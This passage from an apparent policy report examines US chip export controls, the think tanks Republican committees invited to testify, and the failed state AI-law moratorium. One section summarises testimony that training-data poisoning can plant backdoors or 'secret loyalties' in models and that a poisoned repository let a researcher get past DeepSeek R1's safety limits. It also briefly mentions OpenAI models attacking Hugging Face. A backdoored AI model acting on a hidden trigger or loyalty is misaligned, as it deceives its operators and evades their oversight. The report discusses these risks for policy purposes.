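| The same, with 4 percent of US output smuggled | IFP | About 11 to 1 |
| All AI compute in each country | Cass | About 5 to 1 |

The first three rows show how far Huawei is from replacing Nvidia. The last row is the best guide to how much computing power Chinese developers have.

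Even that row doesn't measure efficiency. IFP grants that DeepSeek got as much out of each chip as its American competitors did, and Swanson thought the best Chinese models of July 2026 were nearly as good as the best American ones. Chan told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute". Extra compute does allow more experiments and more users, so the American lead may show up more in how many people and companies can run the best model than in how good that model is.

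### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Opponents of chip controls say the controls push China to build the industry Washington fears. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that China will get better at making its own chips if it can't get American ones.

Huawei's phones are the usual example. Washington cut the company off from American technology, but in September 2023 Huawei announced the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometer processor from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. Brookings' *Ball game's over* treats the phone as proof that Huawei had recovered. According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Chinese companies that once preferred American chips are now designing products for domestic ones. Americans for Prosperity cites research finding that companies hit by export controls increased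 their patenting in related technologies by 65 percent. That suggests more effort, but a company can file many patents without producing a competitive chip.

Supporters of controls reply that Beijing had decided on self-sufficiency long before the United States imposed them. Smith and Burack point out that China has spent over $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and that Xi Jinping announced his "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls.

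That history shows China would have tried anyway, but the controls may still have added to the effort. A Chinese developer who can buy from Nvidia has little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. Beijing's recent behavior is better evidence for the reply. In 2025 it told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20. Washington approved the H200 that December, but China had not received any by April 2026. Feith thinks some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips. If so, lifting the controls would not take away Huawei's customers.

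The evidence from 2026 mostly favors the controls, at least for this decade. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading chip in 2025, the 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

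The same research also supports opponents of export controls, who predicted that Chinese companies would adapt. Huawei built one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. Nvidia's advantage in memory supply should shrink from 73:1 in 2026 to 11:1 in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits to get around its lack of advanced chipmaking machines, though the first AI chip made that way is not due until 2030.

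So the objection could prove right about the 2030s even though it has been mostly wrong so far. How much that matters depends on how fast AI advances. City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, defends the controls by arguing that AI systems will soon do a full day's expert work on their own, which would make every chip far more valuable. A delay of several years is worth a great deal to someone who believes that, but less to someone who expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and who worries more about which country's chips the world will buy in 2035.

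## Which think tanks Republican committees call to testify

Witnesses testify by invitation, and on a Republican-led committee most invitations come from the Republican chair. Hearing records therefore show which groups those chairs wanted their colleagues to hear. In the hearings below, free-market groups spoke mostly about domestic AI rules, and China hawks spoke about chips and espionage.

### Nine hearings

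The table lists AI hearings held by Republican-led committees in the 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027) at which at least one witness came from a right-of-center think tank that works on AI or China. The witnesses include Yusuf Mahmood, who directs AI policy at AFPI, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration who is now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish foreign-policy think tank.

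| Date | Committee | Hearing title | Witness | What the witness led with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2025 | House Oversight (subcommittee) | America's AI Moonshot | Chilson, Abundance Institute | AI's economic benefits, and the rules that could block them |
| April 2, 2025 | House Judiciary (antitrust subcommittee) | Artificial Intelligence: Examining Trends in Innovation and Competition | Chilson, Abundance Institute | Overregulation as the main threat to competition |
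| April 8, 2025 | House Science (subcommittee) | DeepSeek: A Deep Dive | Thierer, R Street | China is catching up, so America should race ahead |
| May 21, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce (subcommittee) | AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership | Thierer, R Street | A pause on state AI laws |
| September 18, 2025 | House Judiciary (AI subcommittee) | AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication? | Thierer, R Street | One national framework |
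| January 14, 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party | Cass, American Compass; Pottinger, FDD | Keeping advanced chips from China |
| April 16, 2026 | House Select Committee on China | China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge | Mahmood, AFPI | Chinese theft of American AI |
| June 11, 2026 | Senate Banking | AI and the American Dream | Feith, Hudson | Export controls |
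| June 30, 2026 | House Energy and Commerce (subcommittee) | American Global Competitiveness at 250 | Chilson, Abundance Institute | American technology leadership, including open-source models |

The list is incomplete, especially for the Senate. It has no hearings from Senate Commerce or Senate Judiciary, and no witnesses from Heritage, AEI or Cato. The absence of those groups from the list doesn't mean Republicans ignored them. AEI scholars often testify to Congress, and some of AEI's work on AI has probably reached a committee.

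The rule also obscures hearings at which chairs chose other witnesses. At its April 15, 2026, hearing on semiconductors, House Energy and Commerce heard from Intel, a technology trade group, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and a Vanderbilt University policy center, according to Nimitz Tech (2026). At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on chatbots in September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley called parents whose children had died or been hospitalized after using them. For a chair who wants to regulate chatbots, these parents are more powerful witnesses than policy analysts.

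The table omits two borderline witnesses. Mark Mills, who testified beside Chilson on April 1, runs an energy think tank that does little work on AI policy itself. Kevin Frazier has written for Cato, but he testified on September 18 as a fellow of the University of Texas law school.

### Free-market groups at home, hawks on China

Think tank witnesses appeared ten times at the nine hearings. Six of those appearances were by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of R Street, who testified three times each. The two men agree on nearly everything and have written together. American Compass, FDD, AFPI and Hudson had one appearance each.

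Chilson or Thierer testified at all four House Energy and Commerce and House Judiciary hearings in this sample. At Foreign Affairs, the Select Committee on China and Senate Banking, all four think-tank witnesses wanted the US government to do more to keep American AI technology from China. This matches the expected split, though the sample is small and incomplete.

Jurisdiction partly explains these choices, and a chair with no ideological preference might have picked the same witnesses. Senate Banking handles export controls and was considering a package of export-control bills in June, so it had good reason to call a specialist like David Feith. House Energy and Commerce handles preemption, which Thierer has written about for years.

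The committee holding a hearing seems to predict the think-tank witnesses better than the subject does. The DeepSeek hearing in April 2025 is a better test of this because it was about China but took place at House Science, which has no power over chip exports. The committee called Thierer, who doubted that export controls could contain China. It also called Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which supports chip controls, but he concentrated on research, energy and talent. The June 2026 hearing at Energy and Commerce was also largely about competing with China, and its think-tank witness was Chilson.

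None of the five hearings on domestic policy or DeepSeek in 2025 had a witness from a national-conservative group, although American Compass, AFPI and the Institute for Family Studies all have views on regulating AI. American Compass and AFPI appear only at China hearings, where they agree with the hawks. None of the China hearings from 2026 had a witness from Americans for Prosperity or Digital Liberty, which oppose tighter chip controls. Republican members could therefore attend either set of hearings without learning that people on the right disagree about the subject.

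At the September 2025 hearing, Neil Richards, a law professor whom the Democrats questioned at length, made the case for state authority. A Republican listening could easily have taken it for a Democratic argument, though 17 Republican governors had made much the same one in a letter that summer. Hank Johnson, a Democrat from Georgia, put the letter into the record.

No witness led with catastrophic risk in any of the ten appearances. At the September hearing, Frazier warned that AI had made it easier to create bioweapons, but he used the danger to argue that only the federal government should regulate the training of frontier models. Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, went further than any other member. He said that AI might reach an "escape velocity" once it could improve itself, called this something "we only get one shot at", and suggested more federal support for safety and alignment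 research, which none of the free-market witnesses had asked for. Some Republican members get their ideas about AI risk from sources other than these witnesses.

### What Chilson asked for

Chilson's first two appearances were on consecutive days. On April 1, 2025, he asked Eric Burlison's Oversight subcommittee to fix the rules for software and the rules for energy.

On software, he warned of a patchwork of state AI laws and cited Utah as a better model. Utah's AI law applies ordinary consumer protection to AI and creates a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under special agreements with the state. The first agreement was with ElizaChat, a mental-wellness app for teenagers. He wanted Congress to protect developers from conflicting state rules and set up federal sandboxes.

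On energy, Chilson pointed out that two-thirds of federal environmental impact statements take longer than the two-year legal limit. He said Texas had added 25 gigawatts of generation from 2021 to 2023, almost double what other American grids added, because it connects new plants sooner and manages overloaded lines afterward. He asked Congress to speed up permits, limit lawsuits and make federal agencies hurry grid connections.

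Republicans took up the energy half. In the transcript of the House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), Burlison asked Chilson what was holding America back. Chilson named permits first and then state software laws, which he said Congress "needs to step in on". Burlison thanked him and asked why Americans should be excited about AI instead of afraid of it. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania asked why Microsoft had chosen power from Three Mile Island, which is in his district, over solar panels. Lauren Boebert of Colorado asked whether coal and AI could keep rural communities from collapsing. Chilson said yes but discussed only AI. Gary Palmer and Clay Higgins questioned other witnesses instead.

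No Republican followed up on state laws. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was the only member who mentioned sandboxes. He liked the idea but didn't want communities to "get buried in the sand". The House Oversight Committee's summary, *Wrap Up* (2025), quotes Chilson on growth before quoting any other witness, and later quotes him on permits, but leaves out his warning about the states.

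At the April 1 hearing, a witness practically invited Republican members to discuss state AI laws, but they talked about coal. Their interest in power plants is unsurprising, since the hearing was on data centers and electricity, though a month later House Republicans were pushing a ten-year moratorium on such laws.

The next day, before the House Judiciary antitrust subcommittee, Chilson argued that AI was already competitive. Eleven developers had built models as good as GPT-4 in 2024, and the largest cloud company had only about 30 percent of its market. He cited the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established companies often shape regulation to keep rivals out. He then made six requests:

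1. Preempt restrictive state AI laws.
2. Limit the liability of companies that build general-purpose models when somebody else misuses them.
3. Create safe harbors, which protect a company from legal trouble if it follows a few clear practices.
4. Write a "right to compute" into federal law.
5. Separate the liability of a model's developer from that of the company that puts it to use.
6. Release more federal data for training AI.

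The second request is in tension with the rest of the free-market case. Chilson and Thierer both say new rules are unnecessary because existing law can deal with AI's harms after they happen. But if a criminal uses a commercial model for a cyberattack, existing law mostly means lawsuits, and Chilson would limit lawsuits against the company best able to prevent the misuse. His reason is that fear of lawsuits could keep small developers out of the market. Still, a member who accepted both parts of his advice would have fewer rules and weaker liability.

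Forbes posted a clip from that hearing in which Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, asked Chilson how the United States compared with other countries on AI. One clip can't show what the other members asked, but Hageman was another Republican who asked about national standing when her party's witness had put state laws at the top of his list.

By June 30, 2026, open-source AI had moved up the agenda. Chilson testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee with witnesses from Boston Dynamics, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Federation of American Scientists. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Hearing on "American Global Competitiveness at 250"* (2026) lists ten bills on subjects from robots to memory chips, none of them a general preemption bill. Chilson's testimony covered most of the ten, including the Open-Source AI Leadership Act.

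Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, sponsored that bill. He told the hearing that China was "dominating" in open-source AI and asked how it had got ahead. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Legislative Hearing on American Economic Competitiveness, Supply Chains* (2026), Chilson answered that the Chinese "had no alternative" but to give their models away, because they could not match America's best closed models. This usefully corrected the question by explaining China's lead in open models as partly a result of being behind.

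The bill passed the subcommittee on September 1. It tells the Commerce Department to support the use of American open models and find out what is holding them back, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). In his antitrust testimony 17 months earlier, Chilson had asked Congress to support open-source AI. Of his requests, this one most closely matches a bill that advanced, but the draft already existed when he testified again in June. Many companies and researchers had also asked for this support, and the rapid improvement of Chinese open models had given Republicans their own reason to provide it.

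### What Mahmood asked for

Mahmood's testimony to the Select Committee on China is the most interesting of the group because it uses a China argument to recommend several policies that people worried about catastrophic risk also want.

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and said China increasingly kept up by cheating. He described three methods:

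- Chinese developers copy American models by distillation, using fake accounts. Anthropic had counted over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 of them.
- They steal trade secrets and could steal model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing more than two thousand pages of secrets.
- They could sabotage American models by planting bad material in the training data. In one experiment, as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior.

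The third was a warning about the future. Mahmood's best example was of a lone Western researcher who had compromised a Chinese model. The researcher had altered text in public code repositories, DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on it, and the researcher could then get around the model's safety limits. Mahmood asked what a Chinese intelligence agency might do with far more money and with people inside the labs. It might even train a model with "secret loyalties", so that the model served China's interests without any trigger.

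Some of his evidence is weaker. He argued that distillation probably explains why the Chinese lag stays so constant, but a steady lag could also come from reading American research or getting each generation of chips late. He conceded that the benefit of distillation is hard to measure. He also said that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had gone to college in China, and that Chinese law leaves such people little choice but to spy if asked. That figure is at most an estimate of how many people Beijing might pressure, not of how many have given in, and those researchers are also a large part of why America leads.

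Mahmood made seven requests of Congress. It should:

1. Set up a task force against distillation, bringing together the National Security Agency (NSA), other federal offices and the companies.
2. Protect employees who report security problems at AI companies from retaliation.
3. Let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for all large American AI developers, including those with no military contracts.
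4. Have the NSA run voluntary exercises in which it attacks the labs to find their weaknesses.
5. Ask the intelligence agencies for a formal estimate of China's progress in AI.
6. Authorize CAISI, the federal testing center, and give it $50 million to $100 million a year.
7. Authorize and fund the State Department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats.

The sixth would be a big change. CAISI had received $30 million in total since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff, although two government documents alone had given it at least 21 tasks. Britain's equivalent had received 11 times as much money.

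Together, these requests would involve the government much more deeply in AI companies than Chilson or Thierer would like. The third is mandatory regulation of private firms, and Mahmood suggested also requiring them to report attempted break-ins by foreign governments. A company that could catch a model secretly loyal to Beijing would also have a better chance of catching one pursuing its own aims. A better-funded CAISI could test for both. Mahmood's proposals fit the loss-of-control problem better than the age checks and antitrust enforcement that his AFPI colleague Joel Thayer recommended that August.

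He never had to call any of this AI safety, so a Republican who dislikes that phrase could vote for the whole list as a defense against Chinese spies. But a law written only to stop spies could leave out dangers that don't involve a foreign actor, such as OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face that summer.

The written testimony doesn't include members' questions, so we can't tell from it which requests appealed to them. By June the Senate had a bill against distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would identify foreign offenders and share warnings with American companies. The bill resembles Mahmood's first request, but OpenAI had sent the Select Committee a memo about distillation in February, and the White House published one in April, so several groups were making the same point within a few months.

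Mahmood also shared the panel with Kyle Chan of Brookings, who told members that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Mahmood, by contrast, described a Communist Party determined to dominate AI by 2030. If Chan is right, Beijing cares less about racing to build the most powerful model than Mahmood's testimony implies.

### Who was echoing whom?

Witnesses and committees often use the same words. The Oversight hearing was about an AI "moonshot", and Chilson called his testimony "Building the Launchpad for an AI Moonshot". The Select Committee's hearing was about China's campaign to "steal" America's AI edge, and the title of Mahmood's testimony referred to China's campaign to "steal and subvert" American AI.

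Committees seem to shape the think tanks' language more than the reverse, since a committee normally chooses its subject before it invites witnesses, who then write to fit. In Mahmood's testimony, a good deal of the framing came from the committee. He borrowed the phrase "arsenal of authoritarianism" from a speech that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had given the previous July, and he cited the committee's own 2025 report to show that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models.

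A fairer test compares a chair's statement with something the witness published months earlier. Darrell Issa of California opened the September 2025 Judiciary hearing, where Thierer and Frazier were both witnesses, with a speech that sounded a lot like Thierer. Issa cited about a thousand pieces of state legislation, and in May Thierer and Frazier had made "1,000 AI bills" the headline of an article. Issa praised the light touch of the 1990s, the period from which Thierer takes his main precedent. He also called the Europeans "the regulators", and in his May testimony to Energy and Commerce Thierer had warned against importing "the European policy model".

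The resemblance is real, but Issa could have gotten these ideas from many other sources. The hearing transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), lists the documents he put into the record that day, including the White House's AI Action Plan, Vice President Vance's Paris speech, a letter from Americans for Prosperity, and an article quoting a Trump adviser who did not want California to set AI rules for the country. In his opening statement, Issa quoted Vance and credited the president but didn't mention a think tank.

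Issa also said all fifty states had "implemented some form of AI regulation", whereas Thierer had spoken of pending bills. If Issa's staff took the argument from Thierer, they altered it. In a count for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden found rules specific to AI companies in only 12 states.

Issa and Thierer disagreed on the remedy. In May Thierer wanted a "learning period moratorium". By September, after the Senate voted down the moratorium, Thierer (2025) asked first for a national framework, though he told the subcommittee that Congress could still try again for a moratorium. When Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to preempting state laws with nothing to replace them, Issa said he completely agreed, and that preemption "without a solution" would not be well received. Laurel Lee of Florida also showed more interest in what would replace state laws. She asked Thierer how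 Congress might give CAISI and its parent agency more authority over standards for frontier models, and he warmly supported the idea.

The Republicans on this panel accepted Thierer's account of the problem more readily than his boldest solution, and not all of them shared his priorities. Ben Cline of Virginia spent much of his time on copyright and asked Frazier whether creators should be able to sue over tampering with labels that show where a work came from. Frazier thought allowing such lawsuits would be a serious barrier to innovation.

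### Why an invitation proves so little

Witness lists are weak evidence of a think tank's influence, because chairs invite people who already agree with them. Issa favored a national approach before Thierer testified, as the title of his hearing, "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication", makes fairly clear. He also announced that it might be the last AI hearing before members started amending bills.

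The same witness list could result from R Street persuading the chair over several years, from the chair wanting an expert to publicly support a view he had reached on his own, or from a busy aide calling someone who had testified before. Inviting a witness already known to be reliable saves the staff work. Chilson's antitrust testimony cites his earlier appearances before Senate Rules in 2023 and House Oversight in 2024.

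After the hearing, Issa sent written follow-up questions to Thierer, Frazier and David Bray of the Stimson Center, and the committee printed their answers. He sent none to Richards, the only witness who had firmly opposed preemption, so the record contains more material supporting Issa's side.

Invitations show which think tanks have access and which arguments a chair is happy to be associated with. Testimony can also influence members who came without a firm view, which probably describes most of them on AI. But to show that a witness changed a committee's mind, a researcher would need further evidence, such as a member who switched sides or a bill that copied an unusual proposal. The nine hearings offer no clear case of either.

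The hawks' record has the same weakness. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) opens with a promise to "dispel a few myths" that were misleading policymakers about China. But the hearing's title was already about winning an arms race, and Cass was also there to oppose chip sales. The administration most needed persuading. It had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 the month before. In cases like this, a chair may call witnesses to put pressure on someone outside the committee. Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) similarly gave senators a list of questions for the Commerce Department and six bills to pass.

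### After the midterms

Democrats take control of the House, where eight of the nine hearings took place, in January 2027. Democratic chairs will then choose the subjects and titles of hearings and most of the witnesses. The Senate works the same way, and the chair's party picks most of the witnesses.

Republicans on a House committee will usually have one witness to suggest instead of two or three. At the 2025 Oversight hearing, Republicans had a data center lobbyist, an energy analyst and Chilson, while Democrats had one witness, from Public Citizen. With those numbers reversed, Republicans could no longer pair American Compass with FDD, as they did at Foreign Affairs, and would have to decide which part of the right speaks for them. Future witness lists should be better evidence of the party's preferences than past ones, because one witness can't satisfy several factions.

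The free-market groups probably stand to lose the most invitations. Their six appearances depended on Republican chairs who wanted to hear that AI needs fewer rules, and Londoño of Cato expects the new Congress to want heavy regulation. Committees will still call them, though. Chilson testified to the Senate Rules Committee in 2023, when Democrats ran the Senate, and a Republican facing a strict Democratic bill will want a witness who can argue against it in detail. R Street and Abundance are the obvious places to find one.

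The change may barely affect China hawks. Feith described the Senate's work on export controls as notably bipartisan, and a Democratic chair who wants to criticize the administration for selling chips to China could invite a Hudson or FDD scholar to do it. National-conservative groups might gain. A Democrat with a bill on chatbots and children would benefit from a conservative witness who supports it, and the Institute for Family Studies could supply one. Republicans on House Energy and Commerce might then hear the conservative case for regulating AI from a Democrat's witness.

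## The state-law moratorium, from think-tank proposal to Senate defeat and after

The history of the moratorium on state AI laws comes close to showing a committee adopting a think tank's idea, which witness lists rarely do. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a moratorium a year before House Republicans put a version into a budget bill. Both texts are public, so readers can compare them.

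### The 2024 proposal

Thierer set out the idea on May 29, 2024, in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. Colorado had just enacted its law on AI discrimination, and California legislators were moving quickly on a bill about frontier models. Others were calling for a pause in AI development, and Thierer borrowed their term, writing that "the pause most needed today" was on regulation.

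His "learning period moratorium" had four parts:

1. Block any new general-purpose AI regulator.
2. Disallow new licensing schemes.
3. Block "open-ended algorithmic liability".
4. Preempt "confusing state and local regulatory enactments" that get in the way of a competitive national market.

The moratorium would have restrained the federal government as well as the states. Thierer was worried about more than 100 AI measures in Congress and about President Biden's executive order on AI, and he wanted to limit "burdensome new federal AI mandates."

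He did not say how long the moratorium should last. He accepted that it would need exceptions for areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement. The most concrete form of learning in the plan was a federal review during the moratorium. Agencies would have to check whether their existing rules already covered AI or overregulated it, and look for ways AI could improve government services.

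The boundaries of the pause were vague. Thierer wrote that policymakers could still "fill gaps as necessary", but a law that fills a gap is a new AI regulation, and he gave no test for telling such laws from the mandates he wanted to stop. He also cited as a precedent Congress's 1996 instruction that the Federal Communications Commission refrain from regulating in certain cases, though he complained that the commission mostly ignores it.

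Within a week, Thierer (2024) took the proposal to Congress, recommending it to the Joint Economic Committee on June 4 as part of an "AI Opportunity Agenda". The following spring, he sent it to House Energy and Commerce, the committee that would write the bill. He addressed *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer 2025), dated April 3, to Chairman Brett Guthrie and Vice Chairman John Joyce, who had asked for ideas about data privacy. The committee published its own moratorium 38 days later. The filing is the strongest link between the paper and the bill, but it proves only that the committee received the idea.

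### What the House wrote

The text came out on Sunday, May 11, 2025, two days before the committee was due to amend its part of the budget bill. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. The copy in *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows the ban in a section about modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems with AI.

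The moratorium's wording changed before the House voted. The new version covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the budget bill containing the moratorium 215–214 on May 22.

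| | Thierer's proposal, May 2024 | House-passed text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not stated | Ten years |
| State and local rules | Preempt those that interfere with a national market | Stop enforcement of nearly all AI-specific rules, including existing ones |
| New federal rules | Limited too | Not limited |
| Left to the states | Education, insurance, law enforcement and some other areas | Criminal laws, and laws that "facilitate" AI |
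| Federal agencies | Review their rules and find uses for AI | The Commerce Department adopts AI systems |

The House kept the basic idea, a time-limited ban that covered cities and counties as well as states. The phrase about interstate commerce resembles Thierer's, but it comes from the Constitution, and any lawyer drafting a preemption clause might have used it. The drafters dropped the limits on the federal government, the carve-outs Thierer had named, the words "learning period" and the agency reviews, so their version did not require anyone to study the issue during the ban.

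Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, credited Thierer with the idea but called the House version much broader. He thought Thierer had proposed to stop only rules on developers, which he compared to telling Ford what cars it can build, and not rules on users, which he compared to speed limits. That reading is a bit generous, since Thierer's first example of overreach was the Colorado law, which also covers businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. But Lichfield is right that the House version would have frozen many laws that had little to do with building models, such as bans on deepfakes in political campaigns.

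Thierer endorsed the broader text anyway. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025), a question-and-answer page from June, described the moratorium as covering any law that "specifically targets" AI or automated decision systems. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a paper for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argued that the bill's definitions were loose enough to cover virtually any computational tool. An aide who read only R Street's page would have thought the bill narrower than its critics did.

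### The hearing of May 21

A House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held its hearing on AI regulation eight days after the committee took up the moratorium and one day before the House passed it. The witnesses testified too late to shape the text in committee, but they could still help defend it.

In a May 19 memo for the hearing, Republican staff asked whether a "patchwork" of state laws was undermining American competitiveness, what the European Union's AI Act showed about overregulation, and what would happen if China deployed AI faster. *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*, a news report that the R Street Institute reposted, quotes the memo at length. The quoted passages don't use the phrase "learning period".

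In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (Thierer 2025), Thierer covered the same three subjects, saying that American companies were caught between a "Brussels Effect" and a "Sacramento Effect" while China was catching up. But the match is poor evidence that the staff had copied him. His 2024 paper doesn't mention Europe, and Guthrie, the chairman, had been making the argument in public for two months. Thierer ended his testimony by quoting Guthrie's statement in March that America should not "regulate like Europe or California regulates".

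The word "patchwork" also came from outside R Street. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado used it when he signed his state's AI law, and Thierer quoted him. By the time of the hearing, both parties were using it. In the hearing record, published as *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025), Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan called the ten-year ban an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry" but agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers.

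Joyce, who delivered Guthrie's opening statement, sounded like Thierer when he warned that legislators had introduced over 1,000 AI bills since January and that small companies would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules. He also argued, as Thierer had not, that the Commerce Department needed to adopt AI and that state rules might keep companies from building the tools or lead them to charge taxpayers more.

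This argument was probably meant for the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule allows any senator to challenge a provision with no real effect on federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws looked vulnerable to such a challenge, and Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio, who supported the ban, had already said he was unsure it could get through (Fortune, 2025). Joyce's point about the taxpayer connected the ban to the budget.

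Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, defended the ban on different grounds, saying he wanted everyone "motivated to come to the table". "No one wants this to be 10 years, right?" he said, and he would have preferred "months, not years". AEI's technology site published a post with the same argument, that Congress could avoid hard decisions as long as states were acting and that a moratorium would take away this "escape hatch".

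Thierer wanted a moratorium to give lawmakers more time, but Obernolte hoped it would make them act faster. Trahan doubted that it would. She reminded the subcommittee that it had written a bipartisan privacy bill, and that Republican leaders had killed it after the big technology companies lobbied against it.

### Who else was pushing for it

Businesses wanted the moratorium at least as much as R Street did. Large AI companies and their trade associations had asked for preemption in submissions to the White House's AI Action Plan, and Alvarez reports that they then lobbied for the moratorium. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent a letter supporting it on behalf of hundreds of businesses, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. OpenAI had proposed that any federal requirements on AI companies be voluntary.

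The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), the official record of the hearing, lists letters from business groups to the congressional delegations of Arizona, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Nebraska, New York and Pennsylvania. The dated letters are from the day of the hearing or the day before, which suggests an organized campaign. Opponents also sent many letters, including ones from the associations that represent state attorneys general and state legislatures. None of the listed letters came from a right-of-center think tank, so Thierer's testimony was the only contribution from one.

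He testified alongside Sean Heather of the Chamber, who called for a "timeout" and said the Chamber would support a moratorium, and a venture capitalist who wanted a national framework. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute was the only witness who opposed the moratorium.

The think tank and the business lobby had some overlap, since Thierer had recently served on the Chamber's AI commission. On the day of the hearing, the trade group NetChoice's *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation* also called for a policy based on "permissionless innovation." Trade groups were clearly using Thierer's vocabulary, but companies already had their own reasons to want fewer state laws.

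### The Senate rewrites

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, released the Senate's version in early June. It dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez warns that dropping the exemption could have blocked a Utah law extending the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

Cruz's text also mentioned BEAD, the federal program that pays for broadband connections. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to that money, and states that enforced AI laws risked losing broadband funds. The bill added $500 million to the program, but Alvarez read the condition as probably applying to all $42.5 billion. Thierer did not propose anything like this in 2024. The idea of using broadband money seems to have come from the Byrd rule.

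Conservatives objected to the moratorium throughout June. In a June 6 op-ed for Fox News, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane 2025), Daniel Cochrane of Heritage attacked the House and Senate texts. He wrote that the House version would preempt nearly all state and local AI laws and stop states from enforcing "commonsense safeguards". Seventeen Republican governors defended state authority in a letter, and the Institute for Family Studies published a poll showing that voters opposed the moratorium.

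Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she soon turned against it. She said in a statement that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Heritage made almost the same argument later that year, in a December article by Autumn Dorsey, saying that federal standards should come before preemption.

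On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

### Why it failed

Thierer blamed hostility to technology companies. In the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*, he said that "tension in the conservative movement is palpable" and called "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans "the differentiating factor".

Blackburn's statement supports him, since it casts Big Tech as the villain. But the explanation also suits Thierer, because it blames the companies' reputation instead of the proposal. Blackburn's first word after "exploit" was "kids". Thierer had prepared answers about startups, China and discrimination law, but his 2024 paper doesn't mention children, the subject over which the deal collapsed.

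Alvarez opposed the moratorium but doesn't think 99 senators did. She says it failed because Cruz had to contort the drafting to fit the reconciliation rules. She is right that the vote exaggerates the opposition. Moreno had supported the moratorium in May, and Cruz promised to bring it back, yet at most one supporter can have voted to keep it. Once Blackburn pulled out, supporters had little reason to vote with the losing side.

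Still, better drafting wouldn't have satisfied Blackburn, who wanted federal protections for children to come first. Those protections would have fit poorly in a reconciliation bill, since rules on how platforms treat children have even less to do with the budget. Guthrie's own explanation, that he had not built enough support among Republicans beforehand, is consistent with both of the other explanations.

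### Four more attempts in 2025

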